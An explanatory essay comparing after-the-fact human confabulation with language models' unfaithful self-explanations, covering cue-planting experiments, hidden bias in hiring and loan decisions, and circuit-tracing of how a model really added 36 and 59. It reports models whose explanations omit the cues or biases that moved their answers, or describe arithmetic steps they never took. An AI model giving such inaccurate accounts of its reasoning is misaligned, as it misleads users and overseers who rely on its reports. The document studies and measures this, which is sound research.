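# After-the-fact self-explanations in people and language models as parallel cases of confabulation

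## How people and language models come to explain themselves

A self-explanation is a person's or language model's account of why or how it produced an answer, choice or act. A shopper gives one when an interviewer asks why she prefers a brand, and a chatbot gives one when a user asks how it reached a figure. Most are after-the-fact explanations, given when someone asks what led to an answer that already exists. Psychologists test self-explanations by changing something in a situation, measuring whether people's behavior shifts, and then asking them what influenced them. AI researchers now run similar tests on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text by predicting how a given text continues. To score an explanation, experimenters in both fields need ground truth, meaning independent evidence of what caused the answer.

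### The 1977 thesis

Much of the work on people goes back to a review article, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). It collected experiments in which people misreported the influences on their judgments, and added several small new ones. In one of the new experiments, 81 students memorized a list of word pairs and later did a word-association task. Students who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, learning the pairs doubled the average frequency of the target words, from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet almost nobody mentioned them when asked to explain an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. About a third acknowledged an influence once the experimenters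 suggested it, but these reports matched the actual effects poorly. For some target words nobody reported an influence, and for others many more students reported one than the pairs had probably affected.

From such results, Nisbett and Wilson drew a three-part thesis about people's reports of what influenced their responses, not about self-knowledge in general. First, people often cannot report accurately how a particular stimulus affected a judgment, choice, inference or solution, and any introspective access they have is too weak to make such reports generally reliable. Second, when people do report, they may not consult a memory of the process. Instead, they apply a causal theory, which is an existing belief about what kinds of things cause what kinds of responses, and name the stimulus if it seems a plausible cause. Third, their reports are sometimes correct, but only because the theory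 happens to fit the case. A self-explanation built from general beliefs, without access to the process, is a theory-driven report.

The causal theories come from several sources. A culture states some of them as rules ("I stopped because the light was changing") and passes on others as unspoken expectations, such as that flowers please the person who receives them. People form some from their own experience, like the golfer who believes that a bad round always makes him grouchy, although Nisbett and Wilson suspect that the influence runs mostly the other way, with theories shaping which patterns people notice. When people have no theory to apply, they may look for a similarity in meaning between the stimulus and the response. Nisbett and Wilson imagine a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may only have asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, then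 quickly checked that his worst enemies had not been there.

It follows that we should be able to predict when reports will be accurate. They should be right when the real cause comes readily to mind and seems plausible, and when there are few other plausible causes that had no effect. For example, someone who has just been hit by a stranger in the street will correctly say why he dislikes the stranger. Reports should be wrong when the real cause sounds absurd as a reason, such as the order in which a person inspected several objects.

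Nisbett and a colleague, Nancy Bellows, tested the prediction directly. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counseling job, and the experimenters varied five details across copies: whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged how likable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, then reported how much each detail had swayed each judgment. Observers who never saw the file estimated how such details would sway them. For intelligence, where the culture is fairly explicit about what should count, the true effects correlated 0.94 with the readers' reports and 0.98 with the observers' guesses. The readers were much less accurate on the other judgments, with correlations of −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for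 sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility, and the observers did about equally badly. Across all the judgments, the readers' reports and the observers' guesses correlated with each other at between 0.77 and 0.99.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that if outsiders can match a person's report, even a highly accurate one is no evidence of privileged access, meaning information about one's own processing that an equally informed outsider lacks. The data support this for the groups but less well for individuals, because the correlations compare group averages over only five details, and averaging would hide a woman who knew something particular about her own judgment. Nisbett and Wilson also list weaknesses in their other experiments. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own forecasts of which stimuli would matter were no better than their subjects' reports. The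 planted factor may have been only one of several necessary causes, so a subject who named something else could have been partly right. They also did not interrupt anyone in mid-thought or coach anyone to pay attention, so they do not claim that people could never be accurate.

### Knowing what one thinks and knowing why

People still know a great deal about themselves that nobody else does. Nisbett and Wilson grant that a person knows her own history, what she is attending to and what she is sensing, and knows her emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer can. They call these things content and distinguish them from process, the operations that turn a stimulus into a judgment. Knowing this content sometimes makes a person a better judge of causes than an observer, too. For example, someone who has always hated being slapped on the back can explain sudden irritation that would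 puzzle a bystander.

People easily confuse the content of their thinking with the process that produces it, because the content includes intermediate results. An acquaintance of Nisbett and Wilson claimed to know exactly how he had retrieved his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's last name, which was the same. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain how he retrieved his uncle's name.

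In *Stranger than Fiction* (2017), the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti makes the same distinction about choices. People who misexplain a choice, she argues, still know what they chose and sincerely endorse it, but do not know some of what produced it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) goes further, objecting that sceptics wrongly expect introspection to reveal the psychological causes of a decision process, when its proper object is the process itself. On that view, a person might observe her own deciding quite well and still have no idea what influenced it. The objection limits what the 1977 experiments show about introspection in general, but it does not vindicate the answers people give to "why?", because those answers are claims about what influenced the decision.

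### Confabulation

Confabulation is giving a sincere but ill-grounded explanation without knowing that the grounds are missing. Neurologists first used the word more narrowly. In the late nineteenth century, Sergei Korsakoff described amnesic patients who recounted events that had never happened and believed they remembered them, and German neurologists soon named the symptom confabulation. In 1901 one of them, Karl Bonhoeffer, distinguished a spontaneous kind, full of dream-like ideas, from a "confabulation of embarrassment" that covers a gap in memory. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, a review of memory research, traces how the second kind became today's "provoked" confabulation, which comes in reply to a question and can also occur in healthy people.

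Bortolotti describes a patient, Henry, whose frontal brain damage has impaired his memory. Henry correctly says that he is married with four children, but he thinks he has been married for four months, when it has been thirty years. When asked how he could have four children after four months of marriage, he replies that they are adopted, which is false. He is filling a gap with an answer that fits his other beliefs, without intending to deceive anyone.

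During the twentieth century, clinicians and philosophers extended the term "confabulation" to patients without obvious memory loss, such as people who deny that they are blind or paralyzed, and then to healthy adults giving reasons. In *Brain Fiction*, the philosopher William Hirstein united these cases by defining confabulation as making an ill-grounded claim that the speaker should know is ill-grounded but doesn't. The "should" fits a patient who denies paralysis better than a student who says "Tide", because the student could not have discovered the word pair's effect by being more careful. Bortolotti's account of everyday confabulation requires only that the person is ignorant of some key causes of the attitude or choice and makes an ill-grounded claim about those causes anyway.

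Her hiring example helps distinguish confabulation from similar cases. A company director picks Tim over Arya and explains that Tim had more relevant experience and presented more confidently. In fact the two were equal on both counts, and an implicit bias decided the choice. The director confabulates if she believes she is reporting what moved her but has no grounds for the report. If she knows about the bias and hides it, she is lying. If she says she is not sure but it was perhaps the experience, she is guessing, and her listener can discount the answer. If she instead misread the CVs and acted on the mistake, her explanation is accurate and only her belief about Tim is wrong. If she takes the question as a request to justify the choice, she is making no claim about its causes.

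An explanation does not have to be false to count as confabulation. Suppose experience really had decided the matter, but the director named it only because directors usually do. Her explanation would be true by luck. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* argues that a confabulated recollection can likewise be wholly true and still defective, because it is true by accident. The article also treats "ill-grounded" as inadequate, since some genuine memories lack justification, and looks for the difference between memory and confabulation in how the recollection came about. Anyone scoring self-explanations therefore cannot take a correct one as proof that the speaker had access to the cause.

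It is less clear why people do not simply answer "I don't know." Bortolotti argues that they are unaware of their ignorance. Hirstein suggested that they want to avoid admitting it, but people also produce reasons when experimenters have promised that nobody will read them. *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* (2018) builds on that finding and on people's tendency to cite considerations in favor of an attitude ("it was sheerer") where a bare cause ("I was brought up that way") would also answer the question. It proposes that people want to have met an obligation to know their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson explain the answers without such a motive, arguing that people infer their own reasons much as they infer a neighbor's, and sometimes infer wrongly.

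In language models, confabulation also differs from "hallucination", the term engineers use for a model's false statements about the world. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia has made a factual error, while one that correctly names Canberra but falsely claims to have eliminated the other cities one by one has misreported how it reached its answer. Because sincerity and awareness are hard to ascribe to a program, "confabulation" here refers only to a similar pattern in how people and models explain themselves, and implies nothing about whether a model has a mind.

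### How a language model answers, and what happens when someone asks why

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the conversation so far into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. Each layer recalculates the numbers for a token, drawing on those for the tokens before it. The numbers that the network computes on the way, while processing a particular text, are its activations. After the last layer the model has a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

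p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the "temperature". Raising it makes the probabilities more even. Suppose a user asks for a detergent and only three tokens are possible, with scores of 2 for Tide, 1 for Persil and 0 for Ariel. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Halving T raises Tide's probability to 87 percent. The software then usually picks the next token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one.

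If the word "ocean" had appeared earlier in the conversation, the model might have given Tide a higher score. The word would have affected the score through the model's activations, and the reply, a single brand name, would not have shown this influence.

If the user now types "Why did you say that?", the software appends the question to the conversation and the model computes again on the longer text, which contains the first question, the reply and the new question. It generates the explanation token by token, as it did the answer, using new activations and new random draws along with cached internal results for the earlier text. It does not read a log of the earlier computation. The text includes the word "Tide" but not the 24 percent probability for Persil or the random number that determined the choice. The model's training text is full of people explaining their choices, which makes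 a continuation such as "it is the best-known detergent" likely. That explanation may even be roughly right, since the brand's fame is presumably one reason the token scores well.

Many current models also write a reasoning trace before they answer. Unlike an after-the-fact explanation, this trace can affect the answer.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

AI researchers distinguish an explanation's plausibility, or how well it convinces a reader, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it states what produced the answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) illustrates the difference with a question about football. A model had to judge whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible, with "implausible" as option A and "plausible" as option B. It chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football and that a player like Silva could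 well take one. With the labels swapped, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that goalkeepers or defenders usually take the throws, not midfielders like Silva.

Each explanation would seem plausible to a reader who knew little about football, but neither mentions the order of the options, which was the only thing that had changed. One pair of replies is weak evidence, because sampling alone can flip an answer. If the answer flips with the order across many questions and many samples, the order is a cause, and explanations that never mention it are unfaithful to that extent.

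Here the faithful explanation, that the model favored whatever stood second, would have sounded strange. People face the same difficulty. Nisbett and Wilson remark that it seems outrageous for an object's position in a series to affect how people judge its quality, which is why nobody offers it as a reason. Agarwal and colleagues would expect models to favor plausible explanations too, because developers train them on human writing and then reward replies that human raters find coherent, which in effect rewards plausibility. This argument rests on incentives rather than measurement, and Agarwal and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed way of scoring faithfulness, chiefly because ground truth about a model's reasoning is so hard to obtain.

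### The proposed parallel

When people explain something they did, they often name the usual cause of such acts. Similarly, language models often explain an answer with the reasons that people usually give for such answers in writing. Either kind of explanation can be convincing, and even true, without being based on the process that produced the act or answer.

Experiments have looked for the parallel in three forms:

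- A cause left out: the explanation omits something that demonstrably changed the answer, such as an object's position on a table or an option suggested in a prompt.
- A procedure misdescribed: the explanation sets out a method, perhaps the one schools teach, that the speaker did not use.
- A reason given for a choice that the speaker never made: the experimenter swaps the choice for another, and the speaker defends the substitute.

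## The cause left out: identical stockings and biased prompts

The standard human example of an omitted cause is an experiment Nisbett and Wilson ran in a store. Posing as consumer researchers, they asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. When the interviewers asked why, people talked about the stockings, for instance calling the chosen pair sheerer, and nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewers then asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance.

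Nisbett and Wilson found the position effect by accident while testing whether the smell of the garments would sway people, which it did not. They found the same bias toward the right among 378 people who judged four different nightgowns. They could only guess that shoppers habitually look around first and hold off on choosing what they see early. If so, a shopper who worked from left to right was responding to the order in which she inspected the pairs, and "position" is an odd name for the cause. She might even have followed her own comparison accurately without realizing that it favored whatever came last. *Telling Just What We Know* stresses this difference between a decision process and its causes.

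The experiment establishes that position influenced the group's choices, but not which people it influenced. About a quarter of people would take the rightmost of four identical pairs even if position had no influence, so some of those who denied the influence were probably right about themselves, though not all of them could have been. The preference for the right is also not universal. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists several studies in which people choosing among pens, chairs or pictures tended to take one from the middle. Position seems to matter fairly often, but in a direction that people have no reason to expect, so someone who explains her choice from general beliefs about shopping will miss its influence.

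### Biased prompts

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first tests of this kind on language models. They added a cue to the prompt, a feature that changes the model's answers but has no bearing on which answer is right, and checked whether the model's explanations mentioned it. In one version, the prompt began with several solved multiple-choice questions, with the options reordered so that the right one was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer but asked for the model's own view. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 on questions from 13 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that had been difficult for earlier language models.

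When the cue pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Turpin and colleagues reviewed 426 explanations that supported the cued answer, and only one mentioned the cue. One question asked whether it was plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen." Without the cue, the model wrote that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer and answered "plausible." After a run of examples with (A) as the answer, it wrote that "the eighteen" probably meant a yard line in American football or golf and chose (A), "implausible."

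Turpin and colleagues also tested social stereotypes, which the models had picked up in training. Each question described two people, such as a rich man and a low-income man, and asked something the description left open, such as which of them was incompetent. The descriptions included weak evidence about what each person was doing or saying. The models cited this evidence while choosing in line with a stereotype they did not mention.

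The models' explanations differ from the shoppers' in their timing. The shoppers chose a pair and then gave reasons, whereas the models wrote out their reasoning and then answered. The run of (A)s may have led the model to write its mistaken remark about yard lines, and that remark may then have led it to answer "implausible." If so, the explanation includes a real step toward the answer but omits what prompted that step. A shopper's explanation could be similar if the last pair really did look sheerer to her, but she gave it too late for it to affect her choice. The experiments with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 therefore show that the models' explanations were incomplete, but not that the stated reasons had no effect on the answers.

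Researchers have reused the design on newer models, and Anthropic adapted it to models trained to reason at length. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) put 2,000 questions to two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, and added a remark such as "I like 'implausible' out of all the options." When the remark changed the answer to the suggested option, Qwen's explanations mentioned the remark 22.5 percent of the time and Gemma's 12 percent, after a correction for answers that would have changed by chance. Both rates are well above one in 426, but larger models may behave differently.

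### What moved the answer and what the explanation credits

Planting a cue can reveal only omissions that the experimenter anticipated. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) devised a broader test. They estimate how much each piece of information in a question, which they call a concept, affects the answer, and compare this with how often the model's explanations cite it as an influence. In a question about two job applicants, the concepts might be the applicants' ages, genders and traits.

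A second model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, then rewrites the question by removing or changing one of them and leaving the rest alone. The model under test answers the original and each rewritten version 50 times. If a change shifts the balance of answers, the concept has a causal effect, whose size is:

CE = Σ P′(y) ln [P′(y) / P(y)]

Here P(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question, P′(y) is its probability after the change, and the sum runs over the possible answers. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero when the change makes no difference. If a concept can change in several ways, Matton and colleagues average over them. They also use GPT-4o to record how often the explanations treat each concept as an influence. The tested model's faithfulness on a question is the correlation,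 across concepts, between the causal effects and these rates. A single question has only a few concepts, so Matton and colleagues pool information across questions to make the estimates more stable.

Matton and colleagues illustrate the idea with a question about hiring a nurse. Candidate A is a highly intelligent and compassionate man of 54, and Candidate B is a woman of 26 who enjoys helping people and is good at solving problems. Over 100 trials, GPT-3.5 preferred B 74 percent of the time. Its explanations credited traits or skills in 85 percent of cases, age in 62 percent, and gender in none. The researchers then swapped the genders and changed nothing else. B, now a man, fell to 30 percent, and A rose to 70. B would have stayed at about 74 percent if gender had played no part. The formula puts the effect of gender at 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. Yet the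 new explanations never credited gender either. One of them now counted A's age as an advantage because it suggested more experience, although A had been 54 in the original question too.

Matton and colleagues applied the full method to 30 of the stereotype questions. Average faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o, but the uncertainty ranges overlap so heavily that the ranking means little. A more informative result is that both GPT models consistently cited what the two people were doing as an influence and consistently left out their social identity, regardless of whether either affected the answer.

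In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man checks the oven, and the model must say who is incompetent. All three models almost always declined to choose. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o explained that the description was ambiguous, but when Matton and colleagues removed the references to wealth, both often picked the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had evidently helped stop them from choosing, probably because developers train models to avoid answers that could express a stereotype. The explanations mentioned neither this safeguard nor a bias in GPT-3.5, which was more than twice as likely to pick the man asking for help when he was the rich one as when he was the low-income one.

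### Hiring, loans and admissions

Those questions were ambiguous by design. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for omissions in more realistic decisions about job candidates, loan applicants and prospective students. A language model proposed features of the applications that might sway a decision. For each feature, it wrote two versions of each application, one emphasizing the feature and one removing it. Seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote out their reasoning and accepted or rejected each applicant. The researchers reported a feature as an unmentioned influence if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision flipped.

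In hiring decisions, five of the seven models favored women without citing gender, and five favored candidates with Black-sounding names without citing race. The effects were mostly between 3 and 5 percentage points. But the models cited many other influences, such as where a candidate lived or whether she had worked abroad.

Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing a debt-to-income ratio that was too high, and approved the other, citing good credit that outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision flipped. Each version received only one response, so some flips could be chance, but chance flips should go in both directions about equally often, and these did not.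 A greater worry is that rewriting the applications may have changed more than the intended feature, although Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42 percent of the proposed features after checking for this.

The influences on models' answers change from one generation to the next. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of job applications that were identical except for a name typical of Black or of white Americans. GPT-3.5, from 2023, advanced the white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. Every later model showed either no significant gap or a preference for the Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender. The models answered only "yes" or "no," so there were no explanations to score. But the results show that someone who reads an explanation and supplies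 the missing motive herself can guess wrong. A recruiter who relied on the history of hiring discrimination would have been right about GPT-3.5 but wrong about several of its successors.

The name rarely decided the outcome. GPT-3.5 gave both applicants in a pair the same verdict 94 percent of the time, and in most of those cases an explanation that left out race would have omitted nothing that changed the decision. The omission is a problem in the remaining 6 percent, which nobody could identify by reading explanations one at a time.

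A single explanation can also omit a large influence. In an example from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a woman earned more than $50,000 and named her occupation as the main reason. The explanation did not mention her race or marital status, but the prediction reversed when the researchers changed her from white to Black and from never married to divorced. Since both details changed together, the example does not show which of them mattered.

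### Omission and denial

The shoppers denied that position had influenced them when an interviewer asked about it, whereas the models in these experiments mostly just failed to mention the bias in their prompts. Omission is weaker evidence of confabulation than denial, because a speaker who omits a cause may still acknowledge it when asked.

People sometimes acknowledge a cause when pressed. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord in motion. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. They first explained the idea with remarks like "It just dawned on me," but under persistent questioning slightly less than a third acknowledged the hint. Maier showed some people a useless hint,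 a weight twirling on a cord, before the useful one. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the other had helped, so an admission under questioning can evidently be as poorly grounded as a denial.

Of the models Arcuschin and colleagues tested, Grok 4.1 Fast came closest to volunteering a denial. It mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5 percent of its responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. In admissions it sometimes counted an applicant's background in her favor, while in loan decisions it noted such details and dismissed them as irrelevant to underwriting. Some of these disclaimers may have been true, because 17 of the 30 features that influenced at least one other model without being cited had no detectable effect on Grok.

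Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B a more exact question. They described 65 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion, and told the models to answer as they would have without knowing the person's race and gender. They could check the result by giving the same model the case with those details removed. Nobody can run this check on a shopper, because a shopper cannot forget the stockings and choose again.

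Christian and Mazor scored each answer by its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of "yes" when "no" is the only alternative. Including race and gender in the prompt moved GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.85 from its blind answers, the ones it gave without that information. A shift of 3.85 multiplies or divides the odds by about 47, but it may not turn a "yes" into a "no" if the model was already confident. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 to answer as if it did not know the race and gender, the average distance from its blind answers grew to 9.24. For Qwen, the distance grew from 1.34 to 5.46.

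A model that could detect how far race and gender had moved its answer could have corrected for them. Christian and Mazor point out a similar limitation in people, who are poor at reconstructing what they would have thought before they learned a fact. But the experiment does not settle whether the models lacked the information, because they had to answer "yes" or "no" without working anything out, and the instruction also made them more likely to say "yes."

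For *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), Lee asked six models to match three short exam answers about happiness to their writers, aged 17, 28 and 45. The youngest writer had produced the most formal answer, and several models usually attributed it to an adult. Lee then revealed the ages and asked the models what had led to their guesses. The least accurate model, DeepSeek V4, referred to stereotypes in 68 of 114 explanations. It made this admission only after learning the right answers, and anyone who knew them could have offered the same diagnosis. Lee did not vary how formal the answers were, so there is no independent evidence that the diagnosis was correct.

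### Causes that do not justify an answer

One could argue that these explanations were never meant to list causes. A shopper asked "Why did you choose that pair?" may reasonably give reasons in its favor, and the pair's position on the table is not such a reason. The argument is stronger for models, because Turpin and colleagues had them reason step by step toward an answer, and a worked solution does not normally mention that earlier answers were all (A).

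The follow-up question in the stocking experiment largely rules out this reply, because people still said no when asked whether position had influenced them. Some of the evidence from models does support it. Luo and colleagues also ran their test with an instruction that ruled out the user's opinion as a reason, telling the models to ignore it and decide on the evidence alone. When the opinion still changed the answer, Qwen's explanations mentioned it only 1.9 percent of the time, down from 22.5 percent without the instruction, and Gemma's never did.

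Other omissions are harder to excuse in this way. Matton and colleagues also tested medical exam questions. In one, a 19-year-old has collapsed at cheerleading practice, calls herself fat and refuses hospital meals, and the model must choose a long-term treatment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers depended most on the patient's mental state on arrival, which had an effect of 0.32, but the model never gave this as a reason in its explanations. It almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.10 or less. Since the options included both talking therapy and psychiatric hospital care, her mental state would have been a respectable reason to give.

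Claude Sonnet 4's explanations of its loan decisions fail even as justifications. If a debt-to-income ratio is reason enough to reject one applicant, it should count equally against another with the same finances. If we read the two replies as justifications, the model hasn't misreported its causes, but it has still applied a standard unevenly. The rejected applicant sees only one of the replies, so they can't compare them.

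Luo and colleagues try to remove the hidden influence rather than get the model to report it. They treat anything an explanation leaves out as implicitly judged irrelevant by the model, delete it from the question, and ask again in a new conversation. On questions that included a user's remark, this raised the correlation between actual and credited influences from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma. The procedure changes the answer to fit the explanation, so it can make a decision easier to audit without making the model better at reporting what influenced its original answer.

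## The procedure misdescribed: how a sum was done

An explanation can also describe steps that never took place. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked, "Briefly, how did you get that?", it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. Schools teach this method, but the researchers traced the computation behind the 95 and found that the model had used a different method.

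### Two routes to 95

One pathway in the network estimated the size of the sum by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60, which gave a total near 92. Another pathway dealt only with final digits, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5. Together these results determine the answer, because 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum would have given the same answer, without the model having to carry a 1.

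The model's explanation was partly right. Like many people, it had memorized the sums of single digits, and it used the sum of 6 and 9. But the school method adds the ones before the tens, because the tens depend on the carried 1. The network estimated the total at the same time as it worked out the final digit.

### How the researchers traced the pathways

The method comes from a companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), *Circuit Tracing*. A model's activations are hard to interpret directly because a single unit usually takes part in many unrelated computations. The researchers therefore trained a second network to reproduce the output of the units in each layer using "features." Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognizable, such as "ends in 6." The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Replacing the original units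 with these features gives a replacement model, which approximates the original but is easier to interpret. To study arithmetic, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature.

For a particular prompt, they then calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later one:

A = a × w

Here a is the activity of the earlier feature and w is the strength of its connection to the later one on that prompt. A feature with an activity of 2 and a connection strength of 0.5 contributes 1. The contributions form an attribution graph, a map of influences from the words of the prompt to the answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers delete the weak ones, then label and group the remaining features by hand. The pathways for 36 + 59 are such groups, and Ameisen and colleagues also describe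 a third pathway of intermediate precision.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers checked it by changing features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6," Claude answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. When they suppressed "ends in 9," it answered 91, although the same logic predicts 92, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers. Neither answer is evidence against carrying, since someone who used the school method to add 9 and 9, or 6 and 6, would also carry a 1. Stronger evidence is that suppressing the final digits left the estimate of the total mostly intact, whereas losing the ones in the school method would have disrupted the tens.

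Lindsey and colleagues also found the feature for 6 and 9 active outside arithmetic problems. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year of publication, 1995. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the model was in effect adding 36 to 1959. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

The method could still have missed a carry. Models move information between tokens through a mechanism called attention, and the researchers kept the attention patterns from the original run fixed, even when they suppressed features. A carry that worked by changing those patterns would not have shown up. The replacement model also reproduces the original imperfectly, and the differences appear in the attribution graph as "error nodes," which nobody can interpret. By default, the graph omits inactive features, although a feature's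 inactivity can matter too. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. According to Neuronpedia, a website for this kind of research, several organizations have since replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs, which should help expose errors in the method.

The evidence for the two pathways is therefore stronger than the evidence that nothing like a carry also occurred. A sharper test would replace the final 9 of 59 with a 0 in the last-digit pathway and leave the estimate unchanged. If the model carries, it should answer 86, because 6 + 0 leaves nothing to carry. If it combines an estimate with a final digit, it should answer 96, the number ending in 6 that is closest to 92.

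### Dials and carries in other models

Work on other models supports the general finding but describes the computation differently. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark) studied three mid-sized models and found that the models represent numbers along a helix, which combines a number's size with its position on several circles. The paper proposes that the models add by a "Clock" algorithm. On a circle that repeats every T numbers, the number n sits at the angle θ(n) = 360° × n/T, and adding two angles gives the angle of the sum. To add 36 and 59 on the circle with T = 10, for example, the angles 216° and 324° make 540°, or one full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5. With T = 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which make 342°, the position of 95.

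No step in this procedure carries a 1 either. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as coarse and fine versions of the same method, although some features, such as those for totals that begin with 9, do not fit on a circle. We can therefore be fairly confident that these models do not simply use the school method, but less confident about how best to describe what they do.

Other networks may well carry digits when they add. *Circuit Tracing* concerns models that learned arithmetic from ordinary text, whereas *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) discusses small networks built to do arithmetic. An early one could add five-digit numbers but failed on sums such as 77778 + 22222, in which a carry has to pass through four digits. "I carried the 1" might be a fair description of how that network handled easier sums. Whether that description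 is accurate depends on the model, and the sums a model gets wrong may be better evidence of its procedure than its own account is.

### People who "just knew"

Adults who have solved a small sum usually say they remembered the answer. In *Give or Take*, a study of how sentences affect arithmetic, people reported remembering the answer to 63 percent of additions and counting for 24 percent. The study treats the similarity between these figures and earlier ones as reassuring. But if people share a belief about how adults add, their reports will be similar whether or not they are accurate.

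Kirk and Ashcraft (2001), in *Telling stories*, tested how far such reports depend on the experimenter by varying the instructions people received before solving simple problems. Instructions favoring memory or calculation shifted the strategies people reported. People may have added as usual and described it differently, or the instructions may have changed how they added, in which case the reports could have been accurate. Later researchers have had to allow for the second possibility by timing people first and asking about strategies afterward.

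Response times provide some independent evidence. Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, describe a 1972 experiment by Groen and Parkman. First-graders took about 410 milliseconds longer for each extra unit in the smaller number, which suggests that they started from the larger number and counted up. Adults took only 20 milliseconds longer per unit. Groen and Parkman thought this was too fast for counting. They suggested that adults remember nearly all the answers but fall back on slow counting about 5 percent of the time, which would give the adult average because 5 percent of 410 is about 20.

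Uittenhove and colleagues suspected that adults were counting after all. They had 90 adults solve all 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9, six times each, and asked about strategies in a separate session. Their main analysis covered people who reported remembering the answers to nearly all the small sums. Even so, these people took steadily longer as the numbers got larger when both were between 1 and 4, but not for other small sums. The researchers propose that adults run through the number sequence so quickly that they notice only the result. For 3 + 2, they would move three steps and then two, which would take 100 milliseconds at 20 milliseconds a step.

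Critics reply that memory alone could produce this pattern, because larger sums share their answers with more problems, which causes more interference. They also note that people added 1 and 4 faster than 2 and 3, although counting should take five steps for both. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, answer that interference should slow the other small sums too. When one number was 1, each extra unit in the other number added 28 milliseconds up to 4, but only 7 milliseconds above that.

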